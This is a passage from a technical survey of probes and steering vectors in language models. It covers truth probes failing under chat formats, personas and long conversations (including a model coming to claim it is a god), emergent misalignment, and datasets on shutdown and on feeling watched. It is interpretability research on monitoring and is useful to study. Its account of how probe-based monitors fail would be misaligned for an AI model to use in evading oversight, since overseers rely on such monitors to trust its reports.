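The specific directions seem to affect the model's answers more than the general direction does. On factual questions, steering Llama-8B along the specific directions raised the log-probability of the right answer, relative to a wrong one, by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the general direction had also been fitted to sycophancy data, which may have made it less suitable for factual questions. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general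 directions may be sums of specific ones, as in the example with two axes. If so, a probe could detect truth in many domains even if the model had no single concept of truth to use.

### Instructions in the prompt

The same statement can also require a different probe when the prompt changes. Poulis and colleagues placed the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple, negated and paired statements about cities, the truth directions found with this prompt were nearly at right angles to those found without it in the early and middle layers. Different wordings of the instruction gave closely aligned directions, so the main difference came from whether the prompt asked for a judgement. The result also held when both prompts ended with the same punctuation mark.

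On the new prompts, the old probes' AUROC fell sharply at only some layers for simple and negated statements, but at all layers for counting tasks. The instruction also improved some kinds of transfer. Probes trained on equations with two operations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities with the instruction, but did poorly without it. This may be because a model that has to answer a question is already preparing a "yes" or "no" at the last token, and this preparation may look similar whatever the subject. A probe trained there might transfer well because it detects the coming answer, in which case it would be useful only as long as the model answers truthfully.

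Truth probes trained on plain text can fail on statements inside a chat template, the standard layout that marks who is speaking. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes' AUROC on the chat-formatted statements was 0.92 at layer 56 but no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The average score also shifted between the two formats, so even the layer-56 probe would have needed a new threshold.

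### Over a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues designed their study of conversations to rule out a confounder. Because models learn in training to answer truthfully, a probe for factual answers may instead detect the answers that the model treats as appropriate. To check this, they told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of wrong answers. Factual and non-factual answers then swapped sides along the direction they had fitted without this instruction.

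They therefore fitted a new direction on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, so that it had to identify the factual answer in either case. At the token "Yes" or "No", they compared the direction's scores for the factual and non-factual answers to each question. The new direction still flipped during longer conversations. In one about chakras, the model gradually claims spiritual powers and then describes itself as a god. By the end, non-factual answers about chakras scored higher than factual ones, though factual answers to general science questions mostly still scored higher.

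The model's own answers changed in much the same way:

| Questions | Correct with no prior conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts, before and after the chakra conversation | 99% | 95% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |
| Machine consciousness | 86% | 36% |

Further tests suggest that the scores depend on the role the model is playing. When the conversation was an argument between two language models about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. The scores changed much less when the researchers presented two science-fiction stories as the model's replies to a user's request. One story was about a civilisation inside the sun and the other about a language model that becomes conscious. When the researchers extended the chakra conversation with an exchange in which the model criticised its own conduct, the scores moved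 part of the way back. It made little difference whether Gemma wrote its side of the conversation or the researchers supplied it.

The shifts were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and hardly visible in the 4-billion version. Larger models did better on Bao and colleagues' negation test, so a more capable model may encode truth more consistently across sentence forms but less consistently over a conversation. The evidence for this is weak, because Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and the smaller model may have followed them less well.

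They also tried steering with a direction for whether the model was about to say "yes" or "no", fitted at the token before the answer. Adding this direction to the activations made "yes" more likely when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, it made "no" more likely. After the consciousness conversation, it worked roughly as intended. This direction came from a different token than the factuality direction, so the experiment does not show that the factuality direction controls answers. It does show that steering that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

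### Adopted personas

If truth probes track the role a model is playing, they should also respond when someone assigns the model a role. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models endorsed 41–89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time, compared with 3–6% without it, and the truth probes' outputs shifted in the same direction.

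Ghosh tested whether the persona changes the model's answers by changing what the model represents as true. Removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. A second probe, at the position where the model generates its answer, had scores that correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it too accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. A probe's scores can evidently track an answer closely even when the answer depends little on what the probe measures.

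Ghosh tested only linear probes and is more confident in the effect than in the mechanism. Ghosh's removal experiment shows that the persona's answers do not depend much on the directions the probes use, but they could still depend on truth encoded elsewhere. Ying and colleagues found several perpendicular directions that each classify truth in many domains, so a model may still have other copies of the information after a researcher removes some of them.

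Sturgeon and colleagues found much smaller shifts in probe scores. They had Llama-3.3-70B adopt 15 historical personas, such as Charles Darwin. They then measured probe scores for false claims that each person would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light. They scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Training the model on 300 answers in character made it convincing as Darwin but raised the score of these claims by only 0.05. Prompts and examples also changed the model's statements far more than its probe scores.

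The two studies differ in how far the scores move, perhaps because they used different personas, statements and models. Placing the statement in the user's turn or the model's turn does not explain the difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results both ways. Both studies found that a persona can alter a model's answers mostly through changes that the truth direction does not capture, which matters more for monitoring than the difference in scores.

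Scores changed more with training that causes emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, behaves badly on unrelated subjects too. In Llama models trained this way, the scores of false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues also asked the models "Are you sure?" after they had asserted something false. The misaligned model stood by its claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the models trained on personas. In one exchange they describe, the model playing Darwin stayed in character but withdrew its false claim about the aether, on the grounds that Darwin was no physicist.

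The misaligned training also rotated the truth direction, to a cosine of about 0.58 with the original, so the researchers fitted new probes to the trained models. The old probes gave increases at least as large as the new ones did, which suggests that the rotation did not cause the result.

### Three explanations

One explanation for all these failures is that models have no shared concept of truth, only separate codes for trivia, arithmetic, counting and other subjects. The drop in performance on datasets left out of training supports this, at least for the correctness of a model's own answers. The good transfer among Ying and colleagues' five kinds of truth is harder to explain this way. If the explanation is right, each code may be perfectly linear, but an observer would need new labels for every new kind of question.

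Another possibility is that a shared concept exists but probes read it along the wrong direction. Negation is the clearest case, because a probe trained on the same affirmative data fails in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B but works in the middle ones. A researcher can fix this by choosing a later layer or including negated statements, but such fixes only address confounders the researcher has thought of. Lampinen and colleagues trained their direction to withstand opposite day, and it still flipped in the conversation about chakras.

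A probe might also accurately measure what the model currently treats as true. This fits the conversation results well, since scores and answers changed together on the topic under discussion and mostly stayed the same on others. Lampinen and colleagues are wary of interpreting these as changes in belief, because the scores alternated so readily when the model changed sides in an argument. Ghosh's removal experiment is also hard to reconcile with this interpretation, because we would expect a model's answers to depend on what it treats as true.

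Testing this explanation requires a way to measure what a model treats as true without relying on the probe. In their post *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a language model's behaviour gives little basis for inferring beliefs, because it consists only of text and any prompt may influence the answer. Sturgeon and colleagues tried to measure what a model treats as true with their challenge test. Claims with higher probe scores were more likely to survive the challenge, but the correlation was only 0.21.

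A researcher could narrow the possibilities by refitting the probe on questions about general facts and half of the chakra questions, all asked after the conversation, and testing it on the remaining chakra questions. If one direction identified the factual answers to both kinds of question, the model would still be encoding the facts linearly, and the original probe would have been detecting something else. If no direction did, the model might be encoding the facts nonlinearly or not at all.

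## Linear and nonlinear probes compared on the same activations

When a linear probe fails in a new setting, a natural next step is to try a more flexible one. Several studies have trained different probes on the same activations and labels to see which works best. These comparisons don't establish whether the model encodes the concept linearly. An MLP can outperform a linear probe even on a linearly encoded concept, for example by removing interference from other concepts. Equal performance doesn't show that the encoding is linear either, because both probes may rely on the same confounder.

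### Labels that answer length cannot predict

A probe trained to detect whether a language model's answers are correct may instead learn a simpler cue, such as answer length if the wrong answers in its training data are longer. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Smitali Bhandari and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding "True" or "False" after each answer. They trained the probe on the activation at that word to predict whether the label was correct.

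| Model's answer | Added word | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 1 |
| Right | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

The four cases are equally common in training. Neither the added word nor any feature of the answer, such as its length, can by itself predict the target better than chance.

The target has the structure of an exclusive-or, which puts linear probes at a disadvantage. An MLP probe can compute whether the word fits, but a linear probe can perform no better than chance unless the model has already computed it.

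The labels also protect linear probes from shortcuts better than they protect MLPs. Suppose right answers are usually short, so length predicts correctness 70% of the time. The rule "short and 'True', or long and 'False'" then predicts the target 70% of the time, and an MLP could learn it from the length and the added word. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their MLPs may be doing something like this.

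### Transfer from one trivia dataset to others

They sampled 32 answers to each question from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They trained every probe on the TriviaQA dataset alone and tested it on two others, HaluEval and PopQA. PopQA asks about obscure people and things, often with ambiguous names. Besides an MLP, logistic regression and difference-of-means, they tried linear discriminant analysis (LDA), whose weights are

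w = Σ⁻¹δ

where δ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. The table gives the AUROC of each probe, with a dash where it did not significantly beat chance.

| Model and test set | MLP | Logistic regression | LDA | Difference of means |
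|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.667 | 0.703 | 0.616 |
| Gemma, PopQA | 0.653 | – | 0.558 | – |
| Llama, HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.597 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.678 | 0.649 | 0.661 | 0.589 |
| Qwen, HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.612 | 0.643 | 0.671 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.573 | 0.591 | 0.595 | 0.672 |

The MLP was best in five of the six tests, but its lead was smaller than on TriviaQA. LDA had the best validation score of the linear probes for all three models, so a researcher picking a linear probe would have chosen it. The MLP beat LDA by an average of 0.075 on TriviaQA and 0.041 on the other two datasets.

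With Qwen on PopQA, the difference-of-means probe scored highest by a wide margin, although its validation score of 0.541 on TriviaQA was the lowest of the four probes. Bhandari and colleagues point out that models often respond to PopQA's ambiguous names by asking which person the question is about, and that their automatic marking counts such replies as wrong. These requests made up 15.6% of Qwen's answers on PopQA and about 1% on TriviaQA. They may have lowered the MLP's score, but they probably don't fully explain the result, because Llama asked for clarification even more often and its MLP still scored highest.

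The labels seem to matter at least as much as the form of the probe. The researchers also trained MLPs in the usual way, to predict correctness from the last token of the answer. On TriviaQA, these MLPs did better than the four-class MLPs for Gemma and Llama, but they did worse in five of the six transfer tests. Averaged over the six tests, using four-class labels raised the AUROC by 0.052, while replacing LDA with an MLP raised it by 0.041. Some of the gain from the four-class labels may come from reading a different token.

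Transfer to PopQA also depended on more of the activation. Gemma's activations contain 2,304 numbers. The researchers retrained the MLP on only the directions in which the TriviaQA activations were largest.

| Directions kept | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,304 | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| 256 | 0.744 | 0.736 | 0.656 |
| 64 | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.585 |
| 16 | 0.688 | 0.683 | – |

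With 16 directions, the probe kept most of its ability on TriviaQA and HaluEval but lost it on PopQA. A likely reason is that some directions that matter for obscure subjects hardly vary on TriviaQA, so a selection based on TriviaQA discards them. The loss is not evidence of a curved encoding, because a linear probe can also use thousands of directions.

### Whether better linear probes would close the gap

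Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, argue that simple probes are enough to detect hallucinations. In their tests, the difference of means alone had an average AUROC of 0.834. LDA with shrinkage, which pulls the estimated correlations towards zero, reached 0.920, and logistic regression with a penalty on large weights reached 0.952. Without the difference-of-means direction, the AUROC was 0.499. They argue that nonlinear probes can seem better than they are when compared with a linear probe that uses a poor estimate of the covariance matrix Σ.

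Bhandari and colleagues tested whether a poor estimate of Σ explained the gap in their own results. For Llama, increasing LDA's training set from 20,000 examples to 1.22 million raised its AUROC from 0.557 to 0.610 on TriviaQA and from 0.580 to 0.661 on PopQA, so the poor estimate had accounted for part of the gap. With the full data, shrinkage made little further difference, and the MLP still scored well above LDA on TriviaQA, at 0.687.

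The remaining gap could come from the exclusive-or label, in which case the two studies do not conflict. A plain label of right or wrong does not require a probe to combine two features, so a linear probe may be enough. Comparing an MLP with LDA on plain labels, at the same token and with as much data, would help settle this.

### Medical questions in unfamiliar styles

Mishra and colleagues trained their medical probes on only 800 examples of textbook prose, with plain labels. Across four models and four writing styles, an MLP beat logistic regression by an average of 0.037. The two probes' confidence intervals overlapped in all but one of the 16 combinations, Llama-3-8B on clinical notes. They conclude that the truth signal is mostly linear, but a modest advantage for the MLP would be hard to distinguish from chance because the test set had only 100 questions.

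The difference of means matched logistic regression overall and beat it by 0.070 on clinical notes, whose abbreviations and sentence fragments are furthest from textbook prose. The trade-off was larger when the researchers used activations from the first token of the answer instead of the last token of the question. Logistic regression then scored 0.780 on textbook prose and 0.566 on clinical notes, while the difference of means scored 0.708 and 0.685.

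The penalty on large weights in logistic regression was probably too weak. The activations had at least 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that large a linear boundary can almost always separate 800 examples perfectly, whatever their labels, so the training data did little to determine the weights. Mishra and colleagues suggest instead that the penalty makes logistic regression rely too much on the textbook style, but this is doubtful because a stronger penalty moves logistic regression towards the difference of means. Repeating the test with several penalty strengths would show which explanation is right.

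An MLP has even more freedom to fit chance patterns in its training set. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear probes and MLPs on activations from 25 language models to identify a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". They then retrained the probes with a random label for each word form, which the probes could learn only by memorising words. The MLPs were slightly more accurate than the linear probes on the real task, but their advantage was larger on the random labels. Some of their extra accuracy on the real task may therefore have come from memorisation, which would not help with unfamiliar words.

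### Predicting success before the model answers

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used activations from before a model began its answer to predict whether it would succeed. They tested GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics at three reasoning settings, counting a success when the most common of five answers was right. From the low setting to the high one, the model's success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. An MLP probe's AUROC was 0.79 at the low setting, 0.67 at medium and 0.76 at high. They conclude that longer reasoning makes the success signal less linearly separable without destroying it.

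The MLP did not recover the signal on their other tasks. The table gives results for the high setting.

| What the probe predicts | Training problems | Measure | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the most common answer in mathematics is right | Up to 6,000 per dataset | AUROC | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| The share of attempts at a competition problem that succeed | 640 | Rank correlation | 0.40 | 0.11 |
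| Whether any of five programming attempts succeeds | 458 | AUROC | 0.69 | 0.64 |

For the share of successful attempts, the linear probe's correlation was 0.40 and the MLP's was 0.11 on the same activations, so the MLP's low score must be largely a failure to learn. An MLP with 256 hidden units can easily overfit 640 problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest instead that the signal may have become less accessible. The MLP may also have failed to learn with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, where the linear probe's AUROC on programming was 0.91 and the MLP's was 0.56.

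The MLP's lead in mathematics is also uncertain. Its AUROC of 0.76 is an average over three test sets, one of which, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. At the high reasoning setting, the model solved 28 of them, so the AUROC for that set depends on how the probe ranks the two failures. A different score for one failure could change the overall average by up to 0.17, which is more than the MLP's lead of 0.12. The researchers also trained new probes for each reasoning setting, so these results show which type of probe reads the activations better, but not which extrapolates better.

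### Polynomial probes

An MLP is not the only way to make a probe nonlinear. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended the linear probe with higher powers:

s = b + w·h + the sum over k and r of λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·h)ᵏ

Here k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. Each uₖᵣ is a learned direction, and λₖᵣ is its weight. Squaring a weighted sum produces products of pairs of numbers in the activation, so the probe can detect an exclusive-or. The researchers trained the linear part first, froze it, and then added one power at a time, so each new power corrected the score from the lower ones.

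These probes were trained on about 69,000 prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests. On test prompts from the same dataset, the polynomial probe's F1 score was only 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than the linear probe's across four models, on a scale of 100. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are actually harmful.

The polynomial probe had a larger advantage on two other datasets, both tested with Gemma-3-27B. On ToxicChat, it caught 82.2% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 8.0% of harmless ones, compared with 78.7% and 12.5% for the linear probe. Because it did better on both measures, a change of threshold cannot explain the whole improvement. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it caught 90.0% of harmful prompts, compared with 85.4% for the linear probe, and raised slightly fewer false alarms. A comparable MLP's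 F1 score fell between those of the two probes on both datasets.

This result is surprisingly good for a polynomial, because high powers can grow very quickly outside the training range. For example, doubling u·h multiplies its fifth power by 32. But the training set was large and included many prompts written to evade detection, so the new prompts may not have been far outside its range. Oldfield and colleagues did not test small training sets, where they expect overfitting to be worse.

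### Probes on sparse autoencoder features

A probe can also read the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the activation itself, which is a different kind of nonlinear readout. If each feature corresponded to one concept, the probe could select the right feature and ignore the confounders.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared two logistic regression probes on Gemma-2-9B. One used the original activations, and the other used the sparse autoencoder features whose averages differed most between the two classes. They tested both on eight datasets in which the test examples differed from the training examples. For instance, they translated sentences into another language or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The probe on the original activations usually generalised better.

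To find out why, they took three datasets on which the SAE probe did poorly and had a language model rank eight of the probe's features by relevance. For the probe meant to detect the phrase "living room", the most relevant feature responded to mentions of living rooms and the least relevant to materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024. The same change raised it by 0.052 on a test of logical entailment, so irrelevant features had done some harm in both tasks. For the third task, identifying politicians, the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight features. The SAE may have no single feature for that concept, or its features may respond differently after the shift.

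### Why a cruder probe can extrapolate better

| Study | Training examples | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | 643,000 to 1.22 million | TriviaQA to two other datasets | MLP best in five of six tests, difference of means in one |
| Oldfield and colleagues | About 69,000 | WildGuardMix to other prompt datasets | Polynomial beat linear |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 458 to 6,000 | None, since they refitted the probes | MLP ahead in mathematics, linear ahead elsewhere, at high reasoning |
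| Kantamneni and colleagues | Up to 1,024 | New languages, names and harder examples | Linear usually beat SAE features |
| Mishra and colleagues | 800 | Textbook prose to other styles | MLP slightly ahead of logistic regression on average; difference of means beat logistic regression on clinical notes |

Nonlinear probes mostly did best with large training sets, and the usual explanation is a trade-off between bias and variance. The expected squared error of a predictor is

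bias² + variance + noise

Bias is error a predictor makes because its form is too simple to express the right rule. Variance is error it makes because it has fitted chance patterns in its training sample. More flexible probes usually have less bias but more variance.

The difference of means has high bias because it ignores correlations between the numbers in an activation, but it has low variance because it requires only two averages. For Llama's 3,072-dimensional activations, LDA must estimate 4.7 million variances and covariances. Bhandari and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using activations whose true variance is 1 in every direction. With 20,000 examples, the estimated variances range from about 0.37 to 1.94. LDA divides by these estimates, so it gives some directions almost three times the correct weight. With 1.22 million examples, the estimates are within about 10% of the true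 value.

But a large training set only protects against variance. A probe can also learn something that is true of the whole training distribution and false elsewhere. Suppose the activation is

h = (c + n, n)

where c is the concept, with values +1 and −1, and n is random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The difference of means points along (1, 0), so its score is c + n and it is wrong 16% of the time. LDA finds (1, −1), which cancels the noise and leaves c, so it is always right. Now suppose that in a new setting the second number changes sign, so that h = (c + n, −n). The difference of means still scores c + n and still makes 16% errors. LDA scores c + 2n and makes 31% errors, because it now doubles the noise it had learned to cancel.

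Something like this could explain Qwen's result on PopQA, where the training set was too large for variance to be a major problem, but nobody has tested this. A cruder probe is not always safer. In the earlier confounder example, the difference of means followed the nuisance feature, while logistic regression could find the right direction. The difference of means can go wrong when a nuisance feature has a different average in the two classes, whereas LDA and logistic regression can go wrong when they use one part of the activation to correct another and the relation between those parts changes.

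An MLP's extra capacity helps when the target depends on a combination of features and the training data include examples of how they combine. The four-class labels meet both conditions, because right and wrong answers each appear with both words. Bao and colleagues trained their probes only on affirmative statements, and an MLP had little or no advantage on negated ones. Extra capacity can also hurt when there are too few examples to constrain it, as probably happened with the 640 competition problems.

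Researchers cannot reliably tell from validation data in the training domain which of these risks matters most. For Qwen, the MLP ranked first on that data and the difference of means ranked last, but the difference of means beat the MLP on PopQA. Labelled examples from a second domain would be a better basis for choosing.

### Features that the model uses

A researcher can also keep the probe linear and change which part of the activation it reads. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether probes generalise better when they read features the model uses to produce its answer. They predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly across five tasks and ten distribution shifts, including typos, rephrased prompts and distracting text.

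In one task, the model completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went out, Tom gave a drink to". The right answer is the name that appears only once, and a model can find it by tracking the position of the repeated name. The researchers copied parts of the activation from one prompt into another, searching for directions that changed the answer as expected if the model were tracking that position.

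On familiar prompts, linear probes on these causal features averaged an AUROC of 0.90 across the five tasks, compared with 0.88 for linear probes on the prompt's last token. Across the ten shifts, the averages fell to 0.78 and 0.71. The difference was larger for some shifts. When the names in the sentence task came from another language, the causal probe scored 0.81 and the last-token probe 0.61. On two of the five tasks, the two probes scored almost the same, probably because the last token also carried the causal information.

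Another method used the causal features more directly. The researchers copied them from a new prompt into several prompts the model was known to answer correctly, and measured how reliably this produced the expected output. This method did best on eight of the ten shifts and scored 0.997 on the sentences with foreign names. It takes more compute than a probe because the model has to run again for each copy.

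Huang and colleagues found that some features in early layers strongly affected the model's answer but were poor predictors of whether it was correct, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. The shifts also favoured causal features, because the researchers deliberately changed only details irrelevant to the task.

The approach also depends on knowing how the model solves the task. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, the researchers could describe little of this process beyond how the model handles the multiple-choice format. On familiar questions, the copying method did slightly worse than the model's own confidence in its answer. To apply the method to deception, researchers would first need to know how a model produces a deceptive answer in enough detail to predict what happens when they copy part of an activation from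 one prompt to another.

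## Steering vectors in new contexts

A linear probe can succeed by reading information that the model never uses, but adding a steering vector to the activations changes the output only if later layers respond to it. Steering therefore tests encoding and use together. If a concept adds the same vector in every context, and later layers always read it the same way, a vector made from one set of prompts should also work on others.

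### Making and measuring a steering vector

Most of the studies below use contrastive activation addition or a close variant. Researchers start with multiple-choice questions about some behaviour, such as short-sightedness. For example, they ask whether the model would rather have (A) 100 dollars in a week or (B) 10 dollars now. They make two copies of each question, one ending in the short-sighted answer's letter and one in the other letter, and record the activation at that letter. The steering vector v is the average difference between the two activations. When the model answers new questions, they add λv to its activation at a chosen layer. The multiplier λ sets the strength, and a negative λ steers the model away from the behaviour.

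Tan and colleagues measure the effect using logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. They subtract the logit of the opposite answer from the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour, repeat this at seven steering strengths λ from −1.5 to 1.5, and fit a straight line. The slope is the steerability. A steerability of 2 means that raising λ by 1 multiplies the odds of the matching answer by e², or about seven. Such an increase may still leave the opposite answer more likely, as when the logit difference rises from −6 to −4.

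### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues made steering vectors for 40 datasets, most of them about a model's personality, opinions or attitude to matters such as being shut down. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13 and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at layer 21, the layers that had worked best on validation data.

The effect varied widely even among questions from the same dataset. For every behaviour, the vector made the matching answer less likely on some inputs, which Tan and colleagues call anti-steerable. These made up almost half the inputs in several datasets, so a vector with a positive average effect could still be little better than chance at moving the answer to a particular question in the intended direction.

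Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. The model was easier to steer when the matching answer was B in a dataset about accepting changes to its goals, and when it was A in one about self-awareness. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", those words also had an effect. The training data contained each arrangement equally often, which should have removed any component of the vector that favoured one letter or word, so the bias suggests that the model responds differently to the same vector depending on how the options are arranged. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

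### Changed system and user prompts

To test whether steering vectors transfer, Tan and colleagues added text that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. For a dataset about whether the model thinks it is being watched, they might start the user's message with "You believe you are being watched by humans". In other tests, they made the vector under a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and applied the vector when the user's message discouraged that behaviour, or the reverse.

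Behaviours that were easy to steer in the original setting mostly stayed easy to steer in the new one. The rank correlation between steerability in the two settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Rank correlation measures only how well the order of the datasets was preserved, so it would be 1 even if every effect had halved. On average the effects did shrink, particularly for Qwen.

A weak effect in a new setting could mean that the old vector doesn't suit that setting, or that no vector would work there. To distinguish these possibilities, Tan and colleagues divided the old vector's steerability by that of a vector made in the new setting. By this measure, vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. The rank correlation between transfer and the difference in unsteered behaviour was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. This is inconvenient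 because people usually want to steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do.

### When examples point in different directions

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff et al., 2025) tested whether better training prompts would make steering more reliable. The study used Llama-2-7B-Chat, 36 datasets, and vectors made from seven types of prompt. The prompts combined up to three elements: an answer letter at the end, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. No prompt type was clearly best. Steering shifted the model's output in the wrong direction for 29% to 43% of inputs, depending on the prompt type, and for 3% to 50%, depending on the dataset.

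Vectors made from the same questions with different prompt types had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, although their average effects were similar. This is possible if later layers respond mainly to one direction r. The effect of a vector v is then proportional to r·v, so any part of v perpendicular to r makes no difference. For example, if two vectors each consist of r plus an irrelevant part three times as long, and the irrelevant parts are perpendicular to each other, the vectors have the same effect but a cosine of only 0.1. In real models, however, the perpendicular part may matter. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes a geometry in which the part of a vector perpendicular to the ideal direction helps determine whether steering works.

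Agreement between the training examples was a better predictor of steering success. Braun and colleagues measured it as the cosine similarity between each example's activation difference and the average difference. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. Steering also worked better when positive and negative activations were more separated along the steering vector. The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that agreement and separation each had statistically significant rank correlations with three measures of success across the 36 datasets.

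When a concept's direction differs between subjects, steering with the average direction can have the wrong effect. Suppose that short-sightedness changes the activation by (1, 2) in questions about money and by (1, −2) in questions about health, and that the model detects it in each subject by taking the dot product with that subject's vector. If three-quarters of the training questions are about money, the average difference is (1, 1). Its dot product is 3 with the money vector but −1 with the health vector, so steering with it makes the model more patient about health. If the questions are evenly split, the average is (1, 0), which works on both subjects but has only a fifth of the effect of each subject's own vector.

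When the individual differences point in different directions, their average, the steering vector, is also shorter because opposing parts cancel. Braun found that individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. The reciprocal of this ratio is the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector, weighted by the length of each difference. The average cosine was therefore about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable.

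Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single vector cannot approximate a more complicated representation, but acknowledges that the evidence is only correlational. A fully linear code can produce the same disagreement among the differences. In the standard recipe, the two copies of a question differ only in the final answer, so every difference includes a change between A and B or between "Yes" and "No". Suppose the second coordinate in the example represents only this change. With balanced data, half of the differences are still (1, 2) and half are (1, −2), but short-sightedness now always adds (1, 0), which is exactly their average.

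The thesis contains some evidence that agreement among the differences is not what makes steering succeed. Prompts with an instruction and no answer letter gave much more consistent differences. For most datasets, a vector made from only 10 such pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector made from the full data. But these vectors did not steer more reliably. The comparison is imperfect because every test prompt followed the standard recipe, with no instruction or worked examples, which may have favoured vectors made from prompts of that type.

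### New templates, tasks and languages

Transfer was much better in a study of function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as giving a word's opposite. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) computed these vectors by subtracting activations on plain prompts from activations on prompts with worked examples. The study covered six models and 12 tasks, with eight wordings of each task, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =". The table gives the accuracy of steered Llama-3.1-8B on some of the tasks.

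| Task | Same wording | Other wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| Capital cities | 0.665 | 0.632 |
| English to Spanish | 0.833 | 0.656 |
| Past tense | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| Plurals | 0.845 | 0.887 |

Over the nine tasks that Nadaf reports for this model, average accuracy fell only from 0.61 to 0.56. The best predictor of transfer was how well a vector worked on its own wording, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. Once the task was known, the cosine between the vectors for two wordings added almost nothing to the prediction. The results are somewhat optimistic because Nadaf reports accuracy at the best layer and strength, while someone using a vector in an unfamiliar setting would have to choose both in advance.

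Writing style transferred less evenly. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 styles from answers to short questions such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?". They tuned the layer and strength on such questions, requiring the text to stay coherent, and applied the vectors to summaries and emails. Vectors for writing in the second person and for using headers lost much of their effect in both models tested, while the vector for sounding like a tweet became more effective. Losses were more common in summaries than in emails. However, they used different judging models and scales for the short questions and the longer tasks, so some of the apparent change may come from the scoring. They also kept the original strengths, so a vector that looks weak in a summary might only need a larger multiplier.

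Tests across languages show why a random vector is a useful control. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) used a vector for each language to improve answers to mathematics questions. Accuracy averaged 65.9% with each language's own vector, 63.6% with the nearest language's vector and 62.1% with the most distant language's. A random vector of the same length gave 62.4%, so the nearest language's vector beat it by only about a point and the most distant language's did no better. The vectors transferred well across tasks. Those made from a test of logical entailment raised accuracy in mathematics from 73.6% to 77.0%, slightly more than vectors made from mathematics questions did.

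An unsteered model may behave differently in each language, so *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measures each effect against the unsteered model's answer to the same prompt. It keeps the steering strength fixed across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, and also measures damage to fluency and instruction-following.

Varied training data may help vectors transfer. *DiMaS* (2026) steers models that control robots from images and instructions. Steering learned from many tasks together had more consistent effects than steering learned from one, and it still worked on held-out tasks and on a separate set of tasks. Steering can be less reliable in long conversations. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, a vector that had made "yes" more likely made "no" more likely after a conversation about chakras.

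### Choosing a direction for each input

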